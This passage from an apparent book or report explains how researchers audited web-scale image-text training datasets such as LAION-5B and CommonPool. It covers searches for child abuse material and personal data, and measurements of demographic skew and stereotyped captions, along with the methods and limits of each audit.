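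Human checking avoids this circularity more effectively, provided people look at the right images. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing images just because Q16 flags them, and want people to review the results. MONET's makers inspected the 100 images most similar to a few known NSFW examples and found nothing more to remove. Yet Friedrich and colleagues' four judges flagged 6.1% of 1.5 million web photographs from MONET. Both results can be right, because MONET's detectors screened for NSFW images, while the judges also flagged things like violence and weapons. But inspecting images similar to known NSFW examples can't reveal other kinds of harm.

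Publishing scores instead of yes-or-no labels lets others test the choice of threshold. Birhane and colleagues found a higher Hate Content Rate in LAION-2B-en at every threshold, so their comparison doesn't depend on choosing 0.5. They want dataset makers to release raw scores from several detectors, since someone illustrating children's stories may need a stricter filter than someone making stock photographs.

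None of these remedies makes the categories neutral, but a written policy at least lets people see what they are. A critic can ask why LlavaGuard's policy counts disasters as a safety category, much as Crawford and Paglen asked why ImageNet had a category for "snob".

### Harm in the pairing of image and caption

Even when used together, an image detector and a text detector can miss an image and text that are harmless separately but harmful as a pair, such as ImageNet's picture of a sleeping woman with the word "snob".

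Detectors also lack the context needed to judge a picture's purpose. Q16 flagged swastikas among ImageNet's military uniforms, but such images may look the same whether they come from a museum or a rally. Birhane and colleagues warn that filtering without this context can erase marginalised groups' languages and experiences.

Researchers who looked in 2023 found no detector for hateful combinations of image and text that was general enough for a collection like LAION. Vision-language judges make such a detector easier to build, because they can read a caption along with the picture. LlavaGuard doesn't read captions, because its text input is the policy it applies. A detector would also need a policy for harmful pairings, such as a rule against captions that judge a person's character from a photograph.

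## Finding illegal and private images

An auditor can correct a detector's count by looking at a sample of the images it flagged. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), this check would be a crime for most auditors. Possession is illegal in most countries, and according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions are not allowed to view such images even to verify a finding. The law defines CSAM, and a few organisations with permission to view the images decide which ones meet the definition.

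Private images are usually legal to view. Whether a picture is private depends on who is in it and the setting in which it was shared, and a viewer may not know either. Hong and colleagues, who audited CommonPool for personal information, draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and moving it to a setting with different norms can violate their privacy even if it was never secret. For example, a job seeker who posts a résumé online wants employers to read it but hasn't agreed to its use as training data.

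### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

People had said for some time that LAION-5B contained abuse images, but nobody had measured how many. Thiel began the Stanford study of the dataset in September 2023, after someone outside the university reported suspicious content in it and could not get anyone to act. Thiel described the work in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

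The main tool was hash matching. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that software computes from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images their staff have verified, so software can recognise another copy without anyone looking at it. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the image, so it also finds altered copies, though it occasionally matches a different picture. Neither kind can recognise an image that nobody has reported yet.

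Thiel's team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service based on perceptual hashes. By Thiel's recollection it accepted five addresses a second by default, and at that speed all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The team therefore had to choose which images to check:

1. They started with the images that LAION's own safety classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe, and sent the addresses to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched and checked the images, so Stanford never downloaded them.
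2. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may view such material. The staff rejected false matches and noted cases where they couldn't judge the person's age.
3. They used the embeddings of the confirmed images to find others close to them. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. For candidates that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, they ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, in a temporary cloud environment. The Canadian Centre then reviewed the highest-scoring images.
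5. They compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States.

The human check in the second step also kept false matches out of the third. In Thiel's example, if a picture of a toaster had passed the check as a match, the similarity search would have searched for more toasters.

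According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 aren't necessarily false alarms. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", and some pictures showed people whose age nobody could determine by looking.

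### Why the true number is higher

About 30% of the addresses that Thiel's team checked no longer worked. If the missing images included CSAM at the same rate as the rest, the confirmed total would have been about 1,440 instead of 1,008. The rate among the missing images was probably higher, because websites and police try to take CSAM down. Thiel put the shortfall from dead links at 30% to 50%, and had a "gut feeling" that the full number was two to five times what the study found. There are good reasons to expect an undercount, but that range is a guess and not an estimate from data.

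The study could have missed illegal images because hash lists contain only known images and because the team chose which images to check. An image with a low safety score that didn't resemble any confirmed case would never have reached PhotoDNA, and the study can't show how many such images there were. A random sample would have avoided this second problem, but checking a large enough sample for such a rare category would have taken PhotoDNA years.

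The classifier in the fourth step could find new material, but outsiders know little about how often such classifiers miss it. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on a model's training and performance, for its own CSAM classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports the card's most worrying result, which is that the classifier caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An auditor who relied on it would miss nearly 39% of the abuse images in one group and at most 16% in any other, so the count would understate the total and misrepresent who the victims were. Other developers don't publish such figures, so nobody outside Thorn can say whether the classifier that Thiel used has a similar gap.

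Access to these tools is also limited. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers its classifier for free, but only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A university team that is not allowed to view the images would probably need a partner, as Thiel did.

### What happens without confirmation

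Amazon's reports show how much human review can change the count. The company scans public web data for known CSAM before training its models. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible cases to NCMEC, which made alarming headlines. After its staff reviewed the flags, Amazon (2026) told a US senator that 99.60% had been false and 4,376 were real.

Hash matching is usually far more precise than this. NewsX reported that Amazon deliberately flagged too much to avoid missing anything. A developer using perceptual hashes can do that by accepting weaker resemblances as matches, but Amazon didn't explain in its letter what caused the false alarms.

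Over-reporting burdens the organisations that receive the reports. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty of NCMEC complained that Amazon had supplied almost no information about where the images came from. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says the 1.1 million reports contained nothing NCMEC could act on. Amazon has since withdrawn the false reports and supplied the addresses it had for the confirmed images.

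The 4,376 confirmed cases don't show how common CSAM is on the web, because Amazon hasn't said how many images it scanned. But LAION probably wasn't exceptionally careless, since Amazon also found thousands of cases in similar public data. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 other reports of CSAM in AI training data.

### Removing links without publishing a list of them

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its statement, LAION also cited the duty to erase personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had already downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary steps to keep it out. But he told Hendrix that nobody was sure how the law applied to a few illegal images among billions.

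Cleaning the dataset was harder than finding the images. Developers usually store these datasets in systems that record every change. If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, the change history would have become a public list of them. Thiel had expected to find the links and have them removed, but became convinced that the datasets needed a much larger overhaul.

When LAION removed links to abuse images in Re-LAION-5B, it also removed tens of millions of other links to avoid revealing which ones led to abuse images. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links those were.

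To find the bad links, LAION used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such images from the web. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had swapped the image at a listed address, so nobody at LAION had to open a link, and the check could cover images that had since disappeared from the web. LAION then removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

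LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to material that its partners knew about in July 2024, because many of the links are probably dead. It also says that the number refutes claims of many thousands, but that doesn't follow, because the comparison relied on exact hashes and would have missed resized copies and images that nobody had reported.

Judging by LAION's own figures, exact matching seems to miss many abuse images. The Canadian and British lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's short list. Some of those may be false alarms, because his list included suspected as well as confirmed cases. But unless nearly all of them are false alarms, checking LAION-5B against only the two organisations' 16 million hashes would have left hundreds of links to abuse images in the dataset.

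The two sides also disagreed about how Stanford disclosed the problem. LAION says it heard of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the images for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn a product's maker first so that it can act before the news spreads. LAION's complaint is reasonable, because it took the datasets down as soon as it knew and could have done so earlier. But its leaders had reason to check the datasets themselves. 404 Media found that they had discussed possible CSAM in the datasets on their public chat server as early as 2021. Thiel argues that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation while building the dataset, it could have filtered out every known CSAM image.

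Many of the images were on large, ordinary websites. According to Thiel, these sites compare pictures with hash lists when someone uploads them, but often don't check older pictures when they introduce the system or when the lists grow. A web crawl collects the old pictures along with the new ones.

### Abuse images in a set for building detectors

Nudity detectors learn from pictures of nudity, so the people who build them run a particular risk of collecting CSAM. In 2025 the Canadian Centre examined NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers had used to train such detectors. The pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornographic websites.

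The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images. The total includes images that the Centre knows or suspects to be abuse material as well as "other harmful and abusive material of minors", so it isn't a count of confirmed CSAM. More than 120 of the images show victims the Centre describes as identified or known. The Centre combined image matching with manual review but didn't search for new material, so the total is a minimum.

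That is about one image in 1,000, thousands of times the confirmed rate in LAION-5B. The two rates use different definitions, and a collection drawn partly from pornographic sites should be expected to have a higher rate. Still, a researcher who looked through 3,000 random pictures would probably have come across at least one such image. The set had been available for download since June 2019.

The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Researchers who downloaded the images to help computers recognise explicit content had probably possessed illegal material without knowing it. Those who used only the classifier did not have the images, but they relied on a tool that was trained partly on pictures of abused children. The website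 that distributed NudeNet removed the identified images after the Centre sent it a notice.

### Documents and faces in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues looked for personal information in the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% sample containing 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They downloaded it in April 2025, when 21.4% of the image links no longer worked. Software extracted any text inside the images, and Microsoft's Presidio tool searched that text and the captions for names, addresses, identity numbers and similar details.

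Presidio flagged 3.3 million names in the images' text, but many of its flags were wrong. It often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. The team therefore used the flags and keyword searches only to choose what to look at, and counted only what a person had confirmed. They found passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, and credit cards with names and security codes.

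The researchers studied résumés most thoroughly. Software found 3,634 still-downloadable images whose text included a word such as "resume" or "curriculum vitae". People then removed the images that weren't legible résumés or were clearly samples with invented names. For each remaining résumé, they searched online, usually on LinkedIn, for a real person who matched at least three of its details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

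| Stage | Images in the sample | Scaled up to all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a résumé-related word | 3,634 | 3.6 million |
| Legible and not clearly fake | 805 | 805,000 |
| Matches a person found online | 168 | 168,000 |

After allowing for sampling error, the team estimate that CommonPool includes between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people they could have found online. The "at least 136,000" figure is the low end of this range. The number of real people's résumés is probably higher, because many of the other 637 could belong to people with no public profile. Some of the 168 listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children. Others gave contact details for referees, who had even less control than the résumés' owners over whether their information was included.

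The team tested the face blurring that CommonPool's download software applies by default. They ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 random images, and in 1,445 of them it detected a face when CommonPool's own detector had found none. A manual check of all 1,445 found real human faces in 854 and drawings in 357, while the other 234 were false alarms. Scaling the rate of 854 in 100,000 up to all of CommonPool gives about 109 million images with an unblurred face, with a sampling-error range of 100 to 119 million.

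This number is also a minimum, because it omits faces that both detectors missed and images in which CommonPool's detector found one face but overlooked another. But most of the faces were smaller than 400 pixels in area, about 20 by 20, which makes it hard to recognise anyone from the face alone. Still, 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child under 13.

Some of the private information can be found only in the image files' metadata, not by looking at the pictures. Cameras often store the time, the place and the owner's name in a photograph's file, and CommonPool's download software extracts these details. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The team re-examined 5,000 of them and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which would mean roughly 29 million such images in all of CommonPool. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had a full name.

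The team acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and that their tools miss personal details that don't follow a recognisable pattern. A caption search found about 14,000 more possible résumés, too many for them to check. They also say their sample can't give exact totals for the whole collection, particularly for rare items and duplicates. They see the audit mainly as proof that the collection contains personal information, which can be enough to make privacy law apply.

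The GDPR protects information about an identifiable person even if it is already public, while California's privacy law exempts much "publicly available" information, including what people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption doesn't cover some material a crawler can reach, such as leaked documents or pages that require a login. An auditor could therefore describe the same résumé as regulated personal data in Germany but possibly exempt in California.

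### Children's photographs and the settings they came from

Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for ordinary photographs of children. In June 2024, it reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least 10 states (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported photographs of Australian children in July, and Information Age gives their number as 190. Some captions or web addresses included the children's names, and others revealed where a child was born or went to preschool.

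For each report, researchers reviewed less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than 5,850 images. Human Rights Watch reasonably calls the Brazilian total a likely undercount, but nobody can scale it up as Hong's team scaled up their counts, because the reviewers must have looked where they expected to find such pictures. If 170 in 5,850 were typical of LAION-5B, it would contain about 170 million pictures of Brazilian children, more than the number of children in Brazil.

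Fortune (2024) reported that the Brazilian photographs came from personal blogs and social media, and that Brazilian law requires a guardian's consent for processing a child's data. According to Gizmodo Australia, schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded some of the Australian ones. A crawler also reached a picture from a video that a family had posted on YouTube as "unlisted", a setting that normally lets viewers find a video only if someone gives them the link.

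LAION received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and removed all of those it found in the dataset. It says it inspected them and only some contained private information, but it doesn't explain how it decided. A picture of a smiling child taken from an unlisted video was private in the sense that matters to the family, but if the caption doesn't name the child, someone checking for sensitive details may consider it harmless. The image alone wouldn't show where it came from, and LAION-5B doesn't record the page where a picture appeared, so its makers often have no way to tell.

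As one remedy, Thiel suggested leaving pictures of children out of training data altogether. However, Cretu et al. (2025) found that current detectors can't remove every picture of a child from a dataset. Individual removal requests don't scale well either. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked to have them removed. One of the dataset's makers answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

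### Whether to show what was found

Critics of datasets have often displayed the pictures they object to. Crawford and Paglen filled an exhibition with them, and Lyons objected that the people shown had not agreed to be exhibited. Displaying CSAM, however, is illegal, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that each viewing victimises the child again. Thiel's study shows that critics can have an effect without displaying images, since LAION withdrew its datasets because of a count of CSAM that an outside body had confirmed.

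Displaying private pictures is easier to defend when they are legal to show. A photograph can persuade people who would ignore a statistic, as the response to ImageNet Roulette suggests, and it lets readers check the critic's description. Some would also argue that so many people have downloaded these collections that one more copy in an article does little further harm.

That last argument is a bad one for a critic to use, because dataset makers also defend scraping by saying the pictures were already public. If moving a family's photograph from a blog into a training set wrongs them, it is hard to see why hanging it in a gallery would be acceptable. The gallery may even be worse for them, because it removes what legal scholars call "practical obscurity", the protection people get when information about them is technically accessible but hard to find. A picture still has some of that protection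 when it is one among billions in a dataset.

Describing an image can also expose the people in it. Human Rights Watch described one Brazilian photograph in enough detail, including the children's ages and what they were doing, that someone with a copy of the dataset might find it. With CLIP, a detailed description may even work as a search query.

Hong and colleagues offer the most carefully worked-out alternative. They kept the images on a secure server and mostly published totals. Where they gave examples, they covered the faces, replaced all personal information and rewrote the captions. They searched for the new text on the web and in the dataset to make sure it didn't lead back to the original. They also added false details so that nobody could recognise the person, a technique the researcher Amy Bruckman calls heavy disguise. Their university's ethics board required none of this, because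 it didn't count research on a dataset from the web as research on human subjects.

Heavy disguise leaves readers unable to tell which details are true. This hardly matters for a claim that CommonPool contains people's passports, but it matters much more for Crawford and Paglen's kind of reading, which depends on exactly what a picture shows and which word accompanies it. If a critic had changed the sleeping woman labelled "snob" into a man reading a newspaper, the example would have lost its point.

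A critic in that position could ask the person for permission, or hire someone to pose for a restaged photograph and disclose the restaging. Cretu et al. make a comparable substitution in their experiments on preventing generators from producing CSAM. They replace the illegal category with a harmless one, children wearing glasses, and test whether a generator can still produce images in that harmless category after filtering.

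Readers would still have to trust the critic about the original, unless someone else with access had checked it, as the Canadian Centre did for Thiel. For private images, a data protection authority or a second research team could examine a random sample of the findings under the same security rules and publish how many it agreed with.

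## Measuring bias in who is shown and how they are described

Removing every illegal and private picture from a collection could still leave it biased. Some groups may appear much less often than others. Some words may appear mostly with certain groups. For example, captions about crime may come mostly with pictures of men. A caption may also demean the person in the picture, as the label "snob" did to the sleeping woman in ImageNet.

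In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) use "representational bias" for unequal numbers and "stereotypical bias" for skewed associations. They add "intersectional bias", an unwarranted link between two attributes of the same people, such as gender and age. For example, a collection could have plenty of women and old people but hardly any old women.

A reader can recognise a demeaning caption from one picture, but has to compare many to find a skewed association, because each picture may be accurate. For example, a newspaper may accurately caption a photograph of a man outside a court "suspect". The bias exists only if men appear with "suspect" more often than their share of all the pictures would predict. Detectors and hash lists check one item at a time, so they could pass every picture in a badly skewed collection.

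To measure the skew, an auditor has to count who appears in pictures with the word and who appears in the rest of the collection, but LAION's table doesn't record who is in each picture.

### Two hundred million labelled people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, by Leander Girrbach and four co-authors, annotated the people in that dataset's images. The researchers used a copy from September 2022 that had 90.7% of the original image-text pairs. A detector drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably matched people's. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images. A human annotator checked 200 images and found that the detector was correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% it had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it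 had missed someone.

The team had three vision-language models label the gender in 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained a classifier on most of them. It was 97.2% accurate on boxes held back from training, but this overstates its accuracy because selecting boxes on which the models agreed had already removed most of the hard cases. On two datasets that people had labelled, it was 95% and 90% accurate.

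Race was harder to label. The team used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each one, they searched the captions for related words, mainly names of countries, and took a million boxes from the results. They kept a box only if all three models assigned the category that the caption's keyword suggested. This was true of 33.5% of the boxes for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

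A person in a picture captioned "India" counted as South Asian only if all three models labeled the person as looking South Asian. The classifier's training data therefore consisted of people who fit the usual image of their category, like the costumed "Bahamians" in ImageNet. Girrbach and colleagues also chose the borders between categories, starting from the United Nations' list of regions but moving Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern and leaving Afghanistan out. They call these decisions subjective and publish the full list of words so that critics can dispute it.

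Two people then labelled 648 images. On race, the classifier agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.638, compared with 0.654). The labels describe how someone looks to an observer, and observers often disagree, so this agreement doesn't make them correct. The people and the classifier never confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

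### Who appears

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. The classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. It labelled race as unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people were a majority of those given a race label.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled about a million image URLs from Re-LAION-5B and downloaded the 464,161 images that were still available and unchanged. They ran two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on the 79,902 faces that were large enough to classify. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) instead uses human labels, known as PHASE, for 18,889 images from Google Conceptual Captions, an older web collection of 3.3 million images with alt text.

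| Collection | People | Labelled by | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Conceptual Captions | 35,347 | Three crowdworkers each | 64% | 63% |
| LAION-400M | 199.9 million | Girrbach and colleagues' classifier | 55% of those labelled male or female | Over half of those with a race label |
| Re-LAION-5B | 79,902 | FairFace | 57–61% | 50–60% |
| Re-LAION-5B | 79,902 | DeepFace | Over 70% | 50–60% |

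In all four rows, men outnumber women and White people are the largest group, but the size of the gender gap varies. Sampling error in the Re-LAION-5B figures is about half a percentage point, while the two classifiers differ by around ten points on the same faces. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) argue in *Fairness is in the details* that a statistical test of a dataset's balance must account for the quality of the labels.

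Human labels in PHASE were much more reliable for gender than for ethnicity or skin tone. Workers saw only the cropped person when they judged age, gender and ethnicity, so that the setting would not influence them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for skin tone on a six-grade scale. Almost three quarters of the 84 workers were American. Garcia and colleagues suspect that this shared background raised the agreement on ethnicity, so a more varied group would probably have agreed even less.

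They also conclude that their web-crawled collection is less balanced than MSCOCO, an older dataset that people annotated by hand. The gap between men and women was 28.5 percentage points in the web collection and 23.7 in MSCOCO. But almost 30% of the people in MSCOCO had no gender label, which shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. By ratio, MSCOCO was less balanced. Men outnumbered women by 2.0 to 1 in MSCOCO and 1.8 to 1 in the web collection, and people with lighter skin outnumbered those with darker skin by 7.5 to 1 in MSCOCO and 5.1 to 1 in the web collection.

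### Who appears with which words

Girrbach and colleagues selected every image whose caption contained one of 63 words about crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "terrorist". They left out images whose people were mixed or unclear and calculated how each group's share differed from its share of the whole dataset. For a group *g* and a set of words *w*, this relative change is:

$$\Delta = \frac{P(g \mid w)}{P(g)} - 1$$

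Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show people from some group. Crime words appear in the captions of 200 images, 30 of which show people from the group. The group's share is 10% of all images and 15% of those with crime words in their captions, so the relative change is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 − 1, or +50%.

In LAION-400M, pictures of men were 57% more likely than average to have a crime word in their captions. Compared with the average picture with a race label, pictures labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as likely to have one (+206%). The difference was +51% for Black people, +20% for Southeast Asian, +19% for Latino and +13% for South Asian people, and −22% for both White and East Asian people.

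A caption can contain a crime word without calling the person in the picture a criminal. The list includes "prosecution", which may describe a lawyer, "homicide", which may describe a victim's family, and "battery", which may describe a phone. Girrbach and colleagues don't report how many of the captions accuse the person pictured. If pictures of Middle Eastern people come more often from news sites, that alone would raise the figure. The classifier could also have contributed, for instance by relying on clothing or a desert background to label someone Middle Eastern. The 648 images in the human check were chosen by predicted gender and race, not by caption, so they don't show how accurate the labels are among pictures with crime words in their captions. These doubts apply more to the cause and exact size of the skew than to its existence, since it would take a lot of error to triple a group's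 share.

Another common measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a group and a word occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,w) = \ln \frac{P(g,w)}{P(g)\,P(w)}$$

In the example, the group's share is 0.1 and the crime words' share is 0.02. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of the images, or 20. They actually occur together in 30, so the PMI is ln(0.003 ÷ 0.002), about 0.41. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the two occur together less often than expected by chance. On the same data, PMI and relative change contain the same information, because Δ equals *e* raised to the PMI, minus 1.

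Both measures favour small groups. A group that makes up half of a collection can at most double its share, while one that makes up 1% can increase its share a hundredfold. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use a measure without this problem, Ducher's Z, which divides the excess by the largest excess possible. For a positive association:

$$Z = \frac{P(g,w) - P(g)P(w)}{\min[P(g),P(w)] - P(g)P(w)}$$

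In the example, the group has 10 more crime-word pictures than expected, out of a possible excess of 180, so Z is about 0.06. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose men are 55% of the people in the baseline, Middle Eastern people are 3%, and crime words still appear in 2% of captions. A relative change of +57% for men then gives a Z of about 0.7, while +206% for Middle Eastern people gives about 0.06. Relative change better shows how a small group is portrayed, while Z better shows how close a word is to being used for only one group.

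For facial expressions in Re-LAION-5B, Z was 0.42 for men with anger and 0.19 for women with happiness. The software used to recognise the expressions was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test set, and it could be biased by the same stereotype it was used to measure. The results for gender and age are more reliable. With both classifiers, young women and older men were over-represented, though the shift from women to men came at age 30 with FairFace and 40 with DeepFace. The classifiers gave opposite results on whether Black women were over- or under-represented among Black people.

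In PHASE, annotators judged what each pictured person was doing. They marked 42.8% of the women as posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5.1% of the women as playing sport, compared with 26.9% of the men.

### Topics that need a reader

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for associations without choosing the words in advance. They used a vision-language model to describe each boxed person, then turned the descriptions into embeddings. They matched these to a list of 2,392 topics using sparse autoencoders, models that break an embedding down into recurring features. They then calculated the PMI of each topic with 14 combinations of gender and race.

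For Middle Eastern men, the top topics included Islam, firearms and the military. For Black men they included basketball and assault, and for White women beauty pageants and pregnancy. Some other results seem to come from confusion between words. "Java (programming language)" scored highly for Southeast Asian people because Java is also an island in Indonesia. "Curling" was the second topic for Black women, presumably because the descriptions mention curly hair, and "desserts" for Middle Eastern men probably comes from "deserts". The team discarded Java and said they couldn't explain "volcanic eruption" for Black women.

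A model wrote the descriptions, so some of the associations may come from the model. Crime words were rare in the descriptions (0.1% to 0.3%) but twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people. The team say the model's bias is hard to separate from that of the pictures, many of which show armed conflict.

The measured tone of the original captions also depends on the tool. VADER, a rule-based program that scores text as positive or negative, rated 33% of the non-neutral captions for men as negative, compared with 21% for women. But pysentimiento, the classifier behind the Hate Content Rate, found more hate speech in captions for women. Its developers had trained it on hate speech against women and immigrants, and it gave many of its highest scores to pornographic text. An auditor using only one of these tools would have missed either the more negative captions for men or the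 more sexual captions for women.

### Queer identity terms

Sexual orientation isn't visible in a photograph, so an audit of how a dataset represents it has to start with text. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *SoUnD Framework*, propose asking who is in a dataset, what is in it and how the two are associated. In a short demonstration, they searched LAION-400M's captions for terms for sexual identities and used a classifier to find the topics associated with them. Many of the most frequent topics were sexual. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn", which suggests that the word often appeared in the titles of pornographic videos.

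This association is both skewed and demeaning. Díaz and colleagues warn that filtering out the sexual content could remove nearly half of the occurrences of some identity terms. That would reduce the demeaning portrayals but also make the people those terms describe much less visible. They suggest adding other material to restore the balance, or keeping sexual text with tags so that a model can learn to recognise it without producing it. They call the analysis a toy example and give no error rates for their classifiers, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

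### Classifying people in order to detect bias

Crawford and Paglen condemned the sorting of people by appearance. The audit of LAION-400M did it 200 million times. A critic could argue against it as follows:

1. A photograph can't show a person's race or gender, which depend on society and on how people see themselves.
2. Software that assigns them anyway gets some people wrong and has no place for others, such as non-binary people.
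3. Once such labels exist in large numbers, others treat them as facts and use them for new purposes, including surveillance.
4. An auditor's good intentions don't prevent this, so auditors shouldn't make the labels either.

Girrbach and colleagues accept the first two premises. They describe race as a social construct with no basis in genetic variation, call misgendering a direct harm and admit that their binary labels contribute to the erasure of non-binary people. They argue that they measure perceived race and gender because stereotypes depend on how people are perceived. A model that associates dark skin with crime does so regardless of how the person in the picture identifies.

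This answers the first premise well. ImageNet's label "kleptomaniac" was a claim about a hidden fact, while "perceived as Black" is only a claim about how observers would see the person. But the defence works only if observers mostly agree, and in PHASE they often disagreed about ethnicity (kappa of 0.41).

Against the third premise, the team say they draw conclusions only about whole groups. They give the gender and race labels, and the classifiers, only to people who ask and accept terms of use, and they rule out surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling. The critic can reply that a text search of the written descriptions, which the team planned to release openly, would still recover many of the withheld labels. Many of the descriptions call the person a man or a woman or mention "traditional Middle Eastern attire".

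Other auditors restrict access less. PHASE is public, and Garcia and colleagues prohibit malicious uses, though they admit they can't control what users do. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues supply the web address of each image along with the estimated age, gender, race and emotion of each face. *Saving Face* (2020) describes the same conflict between privacy and representation in audits of facial recognition, where a fair test needs pictures of many kinds of people but collecting the pictures puts those people at risk.

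The auditors' further claim that there is no other way to see the skew, because people could never label a collection of this size, is only partly true. A sample of 80,000 faces is enough to estimate overall shares, apart from classifier error. For the crime words, the team could have labelled just the images whose captions used them, plus a random sample for comparison. Labelling everyone does let researchers ask new questions later, such as how thousands of words for jobs and roles compare with what a trained model produces, but labels that suit any question are also the most open to misuse. The defence is therefore much stronger for a limited, private set of labels than for a permanent set covering a whole collection.

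An auditor can avoid classifying the people in images by relying on captions and using software only to detect whether a person is present. Girrbach and colleagues counted mentions of countries in the captions of LAION-400M. China had the most, almost 1.8 million, but only about 24% of those images showed a person, compared with 38% for India. Countries in Africa and South America had few mentions relative to their populations.

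Captions, however, don't reliably show who is in an image. Earlier studies cited by Garcia and colleagues found that writers often leave out skin tone when it is light. A caption that says "engineer" usually doesn't give the engineer's gender. Word lists also involve choices. Díaz and colleagues offer no standard list of identities because the terms change over time and the same clue can point to different identities. Hispanic surnames, for example, are common in both Latin America and the Philippines.

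People in the pictures can also describe themselves, as in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), where subjects reported their own ancestry and could choose several regions. Auditors cannot ask the people in 107 million scraped images to do this, but they could use such a dataset to measure how often their classifiers' labels differ from people's own descriptions.

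### Which baseline to judge a skew against

A group's share of the images can be criticized only by comparing it with what it should have been. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, defines bias as a measured disparity and fairness as the standard for judging it. The survey finds that researchers mostly aim for either equal shares or shares that match real-world statistics, often without justifying the choice.

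Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use equal shares as their standard. With six racial categories, each would have about 17%, so a White share of 50–60% is at least three times the target. They acknowledge that they treat balance as desirable and that no single mix is best for every purpose. The standard also depends on the choice of categories. If they had kept East Asian and Southeast Asian separate, as FairFace does, the total target for Asian people would have risen from about 17% to 29%.

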